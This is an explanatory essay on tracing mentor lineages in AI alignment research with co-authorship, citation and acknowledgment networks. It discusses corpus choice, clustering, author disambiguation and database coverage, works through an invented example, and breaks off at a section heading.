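# Mapping research lineages in AI alignment with co-authorship, citation and acknowledgment networks

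## What is a research lineage, and what can a network show of it?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A research lineage in this field is a chain of researchers in which mentors pass problems, methods or assumptions to the people whose work they supervise, whether in a PhD, in a fellowship or informally. Where an idea in alignment came from, and whether two groups that agree with each other learned from the same teacher, are questions about lineages.

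Mathematicians can look up chains of supervision in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public register of doctoral advisers. Much supervision in alignment happens outside doctoral programs, so anyone tracing a chain there has to infer it from papers, forum posts and the acknowledgments in them.

In older disciplines this work is called academic genealogy. *Building the Brazilian Academic Genealogy Tree* (2017) uses its usual form, a tree that links each researcher to the people they advised. In *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) collected about 470,000 teacher-student links from Wikidata, an open database, and traced the teachers of 64 winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics back as many as 57 generations. Their data record very different arrangements as the same relation: modern thesis supervision, a medieval master's role in training and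 examining a candidate for a teaching licence, and the *ijāza*, by which an Islamic scholar licensed a named student to transmit a particular text. They treat how ideas spread as a separate question, which a graph of mentors can do little to settle.

On the definition above, a chain of supervisors is a lineage only if something passes along it. *The Nobel Family* (Tol, 2023) traces the academic descent of 668 of the 727 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics to Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor in seventeenth-century Basel best known for opposing empirical evidence in medicine. The chain may be accurate, but the teachers in it plainly did not pass on his view of evidence.

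### Four relations and their records

Maps of a research field often run together four relations between people.

Formal supervision means that one person had the job of guiding another's work. Thesis records and fellowship programme lists can offer evidence of it. It is the closest relation to a lineage, though Tol warns that the formal adviser may not have been the actual teacher.

Two people collaborate when they work on something together, and a paper's author list is the usual record of this. But the list doesn't show whether they were mentor and mentee or friends of the same age.

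Intellectual debt means that one person used another's idea or advice. Papers record this debt by citing documents and acknowledging people, but both records are incomplete. Intellectual debt can exist without supervision, because a researcher can rely heavily on the ideas of someone they have never met.

A shared topic means only that two people write about the same thing. The evidence for it comes from titles, abstracts and recurring words. Two researchers who have never heard of each other can use nearly the same vocabulary because they read the same textbook or because the problem is popular.

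Two people may have all four relations or just one. A fellow who changes subject after a fellowship was still supervised by the mentor but no longer shares a topic with them. A claim of lineage needs evidence that the mentor supervised the researcher and that the researcher's later work continues some problem, method or assumption of the mentor's. An acknowledgment occasionally provides both kinds of evidence, when the author states what the mentor contributed, but the other records seldom provide more than one.

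### How people enter the field

Some alignment researchers train in a PhD under an academic supervisor, as in other sciences, but much of the field developed outside PhD programmes. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe how online communities and research centres formed in the 2000s and came to host much of the discussion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists web forums, career advising and prize competitions, alongside research papers, among the channels through which the field's concepts spread. A newcomer can pick up a problem from a forum and post about it before having a supervisor.

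Many newcomers now enter the field through fellowship programmes, which last weeks or months and place them with research mentors. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, suggests two of these, MATS and SPAR, for finding a mentor and a first project. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a forum guide, sets out a typical order: courses of a few days, a month of technical training, part-time online fellowships (often several in a row), then full-time paid ones. Most fellowships in the guide last about three months and put several fellows under one senior scientist. The AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships. Many entrants come from physics, mathematics or software engineering. A physicist who retrains this way has a doctoral adviser in physics and an alignment mentor who does not appear in any thesis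 register.

Supervision in these programmes is short. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks, with fellow and mentor meeting for at least one hour a week, or at least 10 to 12 hours in total. Many mentors offer more time and answer messages between meetings. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) cites earlier work that puts the average academic adviser-advisee relationship at five years. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one, so some of its mentoring relationships last more than a year.

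Supervision is also shared. In one large group of projects at MATS, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch ideas to the fellows. Whoever pitched the chosen project becomes its primary mentor. Other supervisors may join as co-mentors, and some are as involved as the primary mentor. Most fellows also meet a research manager every week. A fellow might therefore correctly name two or three people as their mentor. One mentor can also work with many fellows. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

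*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, some 600 of them technical. Both figures are rough estimates from forum posts, and they are not directly comparable because some fellows are part-time. Even so, one year's fellows seem to outnumber the people working in the field by about two to one.

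Researchers in other sciences often have several mentors, and this is linked to how their careers turn out. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, who had trained under both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. Those who combined the two mentors' ideas did better. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields and found that students with several supervisors benefited. Students whose supervisors came from different specialisms were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none. A tree that allows each person only one parent can't accurately represent a lineage in which researchers have several mentors.

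### A small invented record

We don't know the true lineages behind real records, so it helps to start with an invented example in which we do. M is a mentor in a fellowship programme. A, B, C and D are fellows there, and S is another senior researcher. Between them they produce four papers and one forum post.

| Document | Author or authors | Cites or links to | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (paper) | A, M | – | – |
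| P2 (paper) | B, C, M | – | – |
| P3 (paper) | A, S | P1 | M |
| P4 (paper) | C | P1, P2 | – |
| F (forum post) | B | P2 | M, D |

D also has a project in the programme but never publishes it. The programme keeps its list of mentors and fellows private.

The four true mentor links are M→A, M→B, M→C and M→D. S and A wrote P3 as colleagues, and S never supervised A. D commented on B's post as a friend.

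An analyst who sees only the documents will propose a list of mentor links, and recall and precision measure its accuracy. Recall is the share of the four true links that the analyst found. Precision is the share of the proposed links that are true. If the analyst proposed M→A and S→A, recall would be 1/4 and precision 1/2. It is easy to raise one while lowering the other. An analyst who proposed every possible pair, in both directions, would find all four true links but also propose 26 false ones.

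### Reading the record as a network

A network consists of nodes and edges. A node is a person, document or organisation, and an edge is a recorded link between two nodes. In a co-authorship network the nodes are people, and an edge joins any two who have written a paper together. The invented papers give five edges: A–M from P1; B–C, B–M and C–M from P2; and A–S from P3. P4 has a single author, so it adds no edge. The post F would not add one either, even if the analyst counted posts as papers. D does not appear in this network.

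A paper with *n* authors produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 edges, one for each pair, so P2 produces three and a paper with ten authors produces 45. The conversion loses information, since the triangle of B, C and M would look the same if each pair had written a separate paper.

**Direction.** Co-authorship is mutual, so its edges have no direction. In a citation network, each document points to the documents it cites, so an arrow runs from P4 to P1. In an acknowledgment network, authors point to the people they thank, so an arrow runs from B to M. Mentor links also have a direction, but in real data the direction can be unclear. Chuma and colleagues found 369 pairs in which each person was listed as the other's teacher. They removed these pairs because a search backwards through teachers would otherwise loop, but they say some of them may have taught each other.

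An edge can also have a weight, which is often the number of times the link occurs. Every co-authorship edge in the example has a weight of 1. A second paper by A and M would raise the weight of their edge to 2.

A **cluster** is a group of nodes that are more closely linked to one another, or more similar in text, than they are to the rest. Clusters can correspond to real groups. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) matched clusters in one institution's co-authorship network of 49,678 authors to the institution's research groups. But in the invented network, the obvious place to divide is the single edge between A and M, which puts M, B and C, who are all linked to one another, in one cluster and A and S in the other, even though M supervised A.

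**Betweenness centrality** counts how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node. A path is a run of edges from one node to another, and the shortest path uses the fewest edges. If two shortest paths tie, each counts as a half. To score M, we look at the six pairs formed by the other nodes: A–B, A–C, A–S, B–C, B–S and C–S. A–S and B–C have a direct edge. The other four pairs are connected only through M, so M scores 4. A scores 3, from the pairs M–S, B–S and C–S, while B, C and S all score 0. Software often divides by the number of pairs, here six, which turns the scores of M and A into 0.67 and 0.5.

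The researcher with the most co-authors does not always have the highest betweenness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) found that Mustafa Jarrar had the most co-authors in its network of researchers, while Nizar Habash had the highest betweenness. Betweenness doesn't measure seniority either. A is a fellow, and comes close behind M only because S has no other co-author in the example. A mentor can be positioned between groups, and so can a fellow who has moved from one group to another, so telling mentors from other co-authors takes further evidence, such as the order of authors or the dates of their first papers.

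### Counting the field, 2020 to 2026

Researchers counted papers before they mapped networks of people. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, set out to quantify a field that until then had mostly had narrative surveys. They wrote a keyword query for each topic in AI safety, a wider label that covers alignment. They adjusted the queries in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, and then ran them in Web of Science and Google Scholar too. The data, which they retrieved on 26 January 2020, cover papers from 1985 to 2019. Research activity rose markedly from 2015, and interpretability contributed most to the growth.

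The study reports papers by topic and year, but contains no network and no information on who worked with whom. Its search queries also limited what it could find. The query for value alignment required both "ethics" and "artificial", so it could miss a technical paper on the subject that lacked either word. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, which suggests that the total includes a good deal of applied machine learning. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that the databases missed considerable work that appeared only in blogs and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's older organisations, had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons.

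In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues included forum posts in their analysis. Network studies followed, such as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). A study from Columbia University has also mapped co-authorship in the field.

Researchers have also continued to simply count papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that the share on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Juric and colleagues (2020), because the earlier study treated ethics and fairness as parts of AI safety, whereas Silva and Oduro made ethics and safety separate classes and assigned each paper to exactly one. A paper on discrimination by a hiring algorithm could count towards safety in the 2020 study and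 towards ethics in the 2026 one.

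## Which papers and posts belong in the map?

Before drawing a network, an analyst has to choose a corpus, the set of papers and posts that the map will cover. This choice partly determines the result. In the invented record, M had a betweenness of 4 and A had 3. If the corpus lacks P1, the paper that A and M wrote together, the network splits into two pieces, the pair A–S and the triangle of B, C and M. Both scores drop to 0, and none of the remaining author lists shows that A worked with M.

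ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories, so analysts have to decide for themselves which papers count. Some pick papers by hand. Others search for keywords and check the results, expand from a set of seed papers, or classify every paper that a group of conferences accepted.

### Reading lists, keywords and seed papers

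Analysts build a hand-picked canon by choosing the papers they consider central, comparing their choice with other experts' reading lists and adding what they missed. The Columbia study, *What holds AI safety together?*, checked its 200 papers against four such lists. Almost everything in a canon is relevant, but canons tend to leave out people with one recent paper and few readers, including many mentees. A map drawn from a canon can therefore show well-known mentors with hardly any of the people they trained.

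A keyword search covers more of the literature. The analyst collects every paper whose title or abstract matches a query, then has a language model discard the false matches using a definition of the field. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, and the query finds 70 of them along with 130 irrelevant ones. Precision is 70/200, or 35%. If the model removes 120 of the irrelevant papers and, by mistake, 5 of the relevant ones, precision rises to 65/75, or 87%, while recall falls from 70% to 65%. The model can't recover the 30 relevant papers that the query missed, because it receives only the papers that matched. The missing papers may be by newcomers who describe an alignment problem in the language of physics or economics, or by people who wrote before the current vocabulary existed.

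ETO, which tracks trends in AI research, used keywords to train a classifier instead. Staff at CSET, a research centre, labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues such as the year of publication, and kept the rules that had a precision of at least 74% on part of the sample. It used these rules to roughly label a training set, trained a classifier on those labels, and used the classifier to sort all the English-language AI articles in its database.

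The definition behind those labels is broad enough to cover explainability and unwanted bias in AI systems, so many of the people it includes would not describe themselves as alignment researchers. But it excludes research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later work are less likely to qualify. This is a serious gap for tracing lineages, because a mentor may use an agenda to set out the problems that mentees later take up.

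Seed expansion uses citations to find papers. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a large example. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which gave about 350 seeds. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of the seeds, and Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety.

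The number of seeds a document must cite can greatly change the map. In the invented record, suppose P1 and P2 are the seeds. If a document has to cite at least one, P3, P4 and the post F all enter the corpus. If it has to cite both, only P4 enters, and S disappears from the map because P3 was S's only paper.

The Claude database leans towards its starting papers and underrepresents work that is not on arXiv, the server where most researchers in the field post preprints, as its author acknowledges. Readers soon noticed that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal, and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, a site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Adding papers that cite the starting papers also moves the search forward in time, since the citing papers are nearly always newer, so it will find a mentor's students more easily than the mentor's own teachers.

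### The 2022 map of papers and posts

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues combined seed papers with a trained classifier. They also gathered blogs, books, wikis and transcripts of talks, but analysed only the two largest non-overlapping sources: 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for research posts that opened in 2018.

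For the forum, they took every post online on 21 March 2022 except event announcements. For arXiv, they began with a bibliography from 2020 and added papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in an alignment newsletter, and papers they found themselves. They were strict about what they included, to keep irrelevant papers to a minimum.

They then grouped the documents by their text. They used SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers, to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for documents on similar subjects. For the many forum posts without an abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. SPECTER's developers had trained it on citations so that a paper's embedding would be close to those of the papers it cites.

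The k-means method sorted the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Take four documents at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with *k* = 2 and starting points at 1 and 2. The first round puts the document at 1 in one cluster and the other three in the second, whose average is 7. The document at 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, so it changes cluster. The averages become 1.5 and 9.5, and the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10} are final.

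The analyst has to choose *k*, the number of clusters. A higher *k* always leaves documents closer to their central points, so analysts usually look for the value beyond which the improvement is small. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They looked at the articles and at who had written most of them before naming the clusters.

| Cluster | Articles | Authors with the most articles |
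|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | S. Levine (55), P. Abbeel (34), A. Dragan (29), S. Russell (23), S. Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | S. Armstrong (154), S. Garrabrant (95), A. Demski (94), J. Wentworth (57), "Diffractor", a pseudonym (44) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | J. Steinhardt (20), D. Hendrycks (17), E. Hubinger (14), P. Christiano (13), P. Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | D. Kokotajlo (21), A. Dafoe (19), G. Worley III (11), J. Clark (10), S. Armstrong (9) |
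| Value alignment | 670 | S. Armstrong (54), S. Byrnes (32), P. Christiano (29), R. Ngo (25), R. Shah (25) |

Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, while tool alignment deals with systems like language models that turn an input into an output. Alignment foundations covers mathematical and conceptual groundwork. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the total number of papers and posts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

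The map also contained a false trend. The number of Alignment Forum posts kept increasing, but the number of arXiv papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the apparent fall came from how they had collected the papers. Many came from bibliographies that nobody had updated since 2020, so later papers were missing.

To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited. They trained it on 80% of these papers and tested it on the other 20%. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which was a much easier test.

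Kirchner and colleagues then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's main AI category and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had started with. The number of papers after 2019, which had appeared to fall, now rose as steeply as the forum's. The correction was surely in the right direction, since the bibliographies were out of date. Its size is less certain because so many of the added papers depend on a classifier that often makes mistakes near the boundary.

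The new papers also affected what the map seemed to show about the field. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team's version for forum readers, describes alignment foundations as largely disconnected from the applied clusters, but reports that the added papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment. Part of the separation had therefore come from the choice of corpus. When the team redrew the map with the new papers, the five clusters still occupied distinct regions. The team did not rerun k-means, and one member agreed, in reply to a reader, that the clusters might look slightly different if they had.

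### Why a text cluster is not a lineage

Different people led different clusters, even though SPECTER's input did not include authors' names. Kirchner and colleagues cautioned that similar text does not imply a shared method or agenda, so the five clusters are not necessarily schools founded by the people at the top of the table.

Stuart Armstrong is the clearest example of the problem, as he is among the top five authors in four of the five clusters, with 239 articles across those four. A text cluster groups documents, so one person's work can be spread over several clusters. If each cluster were a lineage, Armstrong would belong to at least four. His position also reflects how much he wrote. The ranking counts articles, so a mentor who trained ten people but published little would not appear in the table.

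The clusters on foundations, values and governance consisted mostly of forum posts, while agent and tool alignment consisted mostly of arXiv papers. The forum version of the study lists differences in format between the two sources as a remaining bias, so some of the distance between clusters could come from how blog posts and formal abstracts are written.

Text clusters are also likely to reflect shared problems more than shared methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents' research proposals with papers people later published, found that human papers from 2026 matched one another far more often on the problem than on the approach. Titles and abstracts also usually state the problem prominently. A method can be the better clue to a lineage, because a student is more likely to learn it from a particular person.

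A text cluster has no direction either, so it can't show who taught whom, but it can suggest which people to look at more closely. ai-safety-graph's *alignment-graph*, an open-source program, makes such maps from newer papers. It downloads arXiv records in computer science, statistics and economics, then filters them first by set patterns of words and then by comparing each paper's embedding with those of papers already known to be relevant. Users can choose from three clustering methods, and the program labels each cluster using words that are common in it and rare in the others. Because the records come only from arXiv, someone who writes only forum posts will be missing from the map.

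### Classifying whole conferences

An analyst can avoid choosing seeds or keywords by classifying every paper that certain conferences accepted. A tracker published in 2026 does this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences, and also records which organisations produced the safety papers.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used titles and abstracts to sort 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026 into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share of safety papers grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but this should affect the number of papers more than the percentage because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

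The tracker's validation is limited. Its creators revised the model's instructions until they considered the classification fair. They publish the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can inspect a doubtful case. But they don't report the model's accuracy against human labels, and they describe the border between safety and the neighbouring classes as fuzzy.

This procedure includes unknown authors as readily as famous ones. It leaves out people whose work the conferences rejected or never received, including workshop papers, reports, blog posts and papers that exist only as preprints. The effect on the map is large. Alignment foundations was the biggest cluster in the 2022 study, with 31% of the articles. A similar category in the tracker, agent foundations, has 27 papers, about 1% of the total. The two studies cover different years and define their categories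 differently, but much of the difference probably comes from the Alignment Forum, where most of the foundations work had appeared. A researcher could have trained several people in that area without appearing in conference proceedings.

To find the organisations, the tracker's creators searched the opening pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. (The conferences had accepted 999 safety papers that year, but the full text of 45 could not be matched because their titles had changed.)

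The share fell from 56% to 16% even though the number of tied papers grew thirtyfold, because the number of papers without a tie grew from 4 to 804. The starting figure is very imprecise, since there were only nine papers in 2019 and each one changes that year's share by 11 percentage points. The search's creators estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The list is a more serious weakness, because a new university group that works on alignment would count as an outsider until someone added it.

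If this trend is real, it is a growing problem for maps drawn from community reading lists. A list of every tied paper from 2026 and nothing else would miss 84% of that year's conference papers on safety. The map would therefore omit the lineages linking those papers' authors to their supervisors, many of whom are presumably in ordinary university departments. A community list is less misleading for someone who only wants to know whom the fellowship programmes trained, since the programmes are part of that community. But it can't support a claim about who trains most of the people now publishing on AI safety.

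### Matching names to people

Once the corpus is fixed, the analyst has to work out which names belong to the same person, a step called author disambiguation. One possible error is splitting, where one person ends up with two or more identities, for instance because "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" look like different people. The other is lumping, where several people with the same name are treated as one.

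Either error can greatly change a small network. Suppose a database splits A into two people, one on P1 and the other on P3. M's betweenness falls from 4 to 2, and S and the second A form a separate pair, so M seems to have worked with a fellow who never published again. If the database merges C and S instead, A seems to have written a paper with C. Two equally short paths then join A and B, one through M and one through the merged person, and M's betweenness falls to 0.5.

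Many analysts rely on the author identifiers in OpenAlex, a free database of more than 240 million scholarly works. OpenAlex matches papers to authors by comparing names, affiliations, co-authors, citations and subjects (Portenoy, 2023, *Announcing the New OpenAlex Author Data*). This works well for researchers with stable careers. But a physicist who joins an alignment fellowship may change affiliation, co-authors and subject within a few months, so the system could easily assign their physics and alignment papers to two different people. It would then lose the link between their earlier and later work just when a new mentor enters the record.

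In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) tested author identifiers against publication records that 30 institutions keep for their own researchers. OpenAlex split 35.1% of the researchers across more than one identifier, while Dimensions, a competing database, split 19.6%. OpenAlex also often combined different people under one identifier. It had 137,947 identifiers affiliated with more than 40 institutions, too many for an ordinary career, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. When Dimensions added new papers by researchers it had identified reliably, OpenAlex credited only 79% of them to the same person, often because it had created a new identifier. In the reverse test, Dimensions credited 96% to the same person.

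Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, and tested only journal articles, whereas alignment researchers publish mainly at conferences and online. An earlier test, *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025), found less splitting. It sampled 900 authors from China and 900 from the United States who had published in leading journals. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese authors (10%) and 54 of the American authors (6%) had several identifiers. Many of the sampled authors had only a few papers in the sample, so there were fewer chances for their records to be split. Another 72 Chinese and 108 American authors had no identifier.

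Lumping especially affects people with Chinese names, many of which become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications. In a co-authorship network, a profile like this would connect unrelated groups and would probably have one of the highest betweenness scores.

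The identifiers can also change between versions of the database. OpenAlex released a major rewrite, called Walden, in November 2025. Iremonger (2025) reported in *Walden author IDs in works no longer match author IDs in authors* that 30% of the author identifiers attached to papers matched an entry in the table of authors, down from 98.9%. This was one user's experience soon after the release, but anyone who builds a map over several months should keep a copy of the data they started with.

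For a map of a few hundred people, it is safest to check the names by hand against personal websites and programme lists. For larger maps, Porter suggests trusting most the identifiers that agree with ORCID, a register where researchers maintain their own publication lists, and setting aside identifiers with an implausible number of institutions until someone reviews them.

### How well databases cover preprints and references

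Even a perfectly matched author is missing from the network if the database lacks their papers. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, looked for 2.6 million arXiv preprints in OpenAlex and found 97.4% of them. But Miura (2025) reported in a November message to OpenAlex users that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, mostly from 2007 to 2021. Neither source explains the difference. Those years include most of the field's early growth, so a map made from an incomplete version of the database could omit the first papers of today's mentors. An analyst can check for this by looking up known alignment papers before using the data.

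OpenAlex can also hold the preprint and the published version of a paper as separate records. If the analyst doesn't merge them, P1 counts twice and the edge between A and M has a weight of 2 instead of 1.

Forum posts are much harder to find in these databases. Miura and Sakata explain that the major databases generally don't index preprints without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers and archives register for a document. Forum posts normally have no DOI either, so an analyst has to collect them directly from the forums.

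OpenAlex covers references less completely than papers. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert et al., 2024) compared 16.8 million publications that all three databases contained. OpenAlex held 586 million references for them, while the two commercial databases held 725 and 727 million. The main reason is that OpenAlex keeps a reference only if it also indexes the cited document. The three databases had comparable numbers of references to documents they indexed.

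OpenAlex drops citations to works it doesn't index. This is a modest loss for most sciences, but in alignment it can remove the citations that matter most for a lineage, such as a paper's citation of the forum post where its central idea first appeared. *OpenAlex* (2025) gives an example of a document with nine references, of which the database had kept five.

Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that OpenAlex recorded more references for journal articles after the Walden release. But *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* reports that articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals more often lack references in OpenAlex. A citation map can therefore make established groups look better connected than they are.

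The evidence on Semantic Scholar, another free database, is more limited. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of the NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers it indexed from 2022 to 2024 had an arXiv identifier. A corpus built only from arXiv identifiers would therefore miss about one in five of these papers. The figure doesn't measure how many preprints Semantic Scholar misses.

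DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, is more useful for author lists and conference names than for citations. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) matched 3.7 million papers between DBLP and OpenAlex. It took the references from OpenAlex, where many names of computer science conferences and journals were missing or confused. An analyst who wants both conference papers and their references may need to combine databases, and will lose any paper that can't be matched.

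## What do co-authorship networks of AI safety show?

The co-authorship network from the invented record had five edges. M had a betweenness of 4 and A had 3. Three of the edges (A–M, B–M and C–M) join a mentor to a fellow. The other two, B–C and A–S, join people who never supervised each other. Treating every edge as a mentor link and guessing every direction correctly would give a recall of 3/4 and a precision of 3/5. No method that uses only these edges can raise recall, because D published nothing and so isn't in the network.

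### How much should a long author list count?

A paper with 50 authors adds 1,225 edges, one for each pair of authors, and many of those pairs will have had little to do with each other. Newman ran into this problem in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, which built networks from databases of papers in physics, biomedicine and computer science from 1995 to 1999. In one database of high-energy physics, the average scientist had 173 co-authors over the five years, and Newman thought it unlikely that anyone could know that many colleagues well.

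Newman gave each pair on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), then added up the weights from all the papers that the pair wrote together. If two people share three papers, which have four, two and three authors, their edge has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. This assumes that scientists divide their time equally among their co-authors, which Newman calls only a rough approximation. It is especially rough for a fellow who met a mentor every week but barely spoke to the paper's other eight authors.

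An author of an *n*-author paper gets *n* − 1 edges from it, and under Newman's formula the weights of those edges add up to 1. In the invented record, A–M and A–S each have a weight of 1, and the three edges from P2 each have a weight of 1/2. The weights of M's edges add up to 2, the number of papers M wrote with others. C's add up to 1 because the formula leaves out solo papers.

The Columbia study, which maps 200 hand-picked AI safety papers, uses a different weight. Its authors call it Newman's, but they divide by the square root of *n* − 1. A long paper therefore still counts for more than a short one:

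| Authors on the paper | Edges added | Total per author, unweighted | Total per author, Newman | Total per author, Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 1 | 7 |

Someone with one 50-author paper gets as much total weight in the Columbia network as someone with seven two-author papers. This matters because long author lists are normal in that corpus. Its 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, so the average is at least nine per paper. Newman found averages of 3.75 authors per paper in biomedicine and 2.22 in computer science.

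Weights can also change which path is shortest. Newman defined the distance between two co-authors as the inverse of their weight, so stronger ties are shorter. Two people who share only a 50-author paper are 49 apart under his formula and 7 under Columbia's. If a chain of ten two-author papers also joins them, its length is 10 under either formula. The shortest path is then the chain under Newman's formula and the direct link under Columbia's. The Columbia team describes its weights but does not say whether it used them to calculate betweenness.

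Weighting the distances made a large difference in physics. When Newman ranked physicists by their average unweighted distance to everyone else, experimentalists always came top because they work in large groups. With weighted distances they no longer dominated, and a theorist with only three co-authors came fifth out of about 8,000.

But weighting can't remove every distortion. Suppose X is one of 50 authors on a paper from a big laboratory and has also written a paper with Y, who has no other co-authors. Every path from Y to the other 49 authors passes through X, whatever the weights, so X's betweenness is 49, compared with 4 for M, who trained four people. A simple check is to rebuild the network without papers that have more than, say, 20 authors and see who still ranks near the top.

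### What a mentor's position can look like

A mentor may provide most of a newcomer's connections to the field. In Newman's network of physicists, an average of 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to others ran through one co-author, and another 17% ran through a second. Newman pointed out that working with one or two senior people could easily produce this pattern.

By the same count, A, B and C in the invented record each have four shortest paths to other people, three of which start with M. So the measure picks out M for all three of M's published fellows. It also picks out A for S, because all four of S's paths start with A, but A is a fellow who never taught S. The measure finds the person who connects someone to the rest of the network, and that person may be a mentor or just their only co-author.

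Newman also looked at triangles, sets of three people who have all written with one another. His clustering coefficient is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples. A connected triple is a person and two of their co-authors. The invented network has one triangle (B, C and M) and six connected triples, so its clustering coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5.

In biomedicine the coefficient was only 0.066, while most of the other databases gave 0.3 or more. One possible explanation Newman gave is that a biomedical laboratory traditionally has a head who supervises many students and technicians on separate projects. The head writes with each of them, but they seldom write with one another, so their co-authorship network looks like a star with the head at the center.

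Mentors in alignment can't always be spotted in the same way, because fellowships often put several fellows under one senior scientist. If the fellows write a joint paper with that scientist, as B and C did with M, the star fills up with triangles. Newman also had a second explanation for the biomedical figure. In his view, biomedical laboratories often list someone as an author for a small service, such as preparing a chemical, and such people are less likely to work later with the other authors' colleagues.

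### How connected is the field?

The Columbia network covers papers from 2015 to 2025. Academic and company authors form distinct clusters, but over 95% of all authors belong to a single component, in which a path of co-authors joins any two people. AI safety therefore looks unusually well connected, since the largest component in each of Newman's networks held between 57% and 93% of authors.

Part of this probably comes from how the team found the papers. They started from landmark papers and then, among other methods, searched the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers. Papers on one researcher's page all share that author, so this search tends to add papers that already connect to the corpus. Long author lists also add connections, because one person who appears on 20 papers links everyone who worked on any of them, even if most of them have never met.

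A low figure can be just as misleading. Newman's 57% came from a computer science database that covered only about 160 participating institutions, and he suspected the patchy coverage explained it. The size of the largest component is therefore weak evidence of how well people in a field know each other unless the corpus is nearly complete.

### Universities and laboratories in the Columbia map

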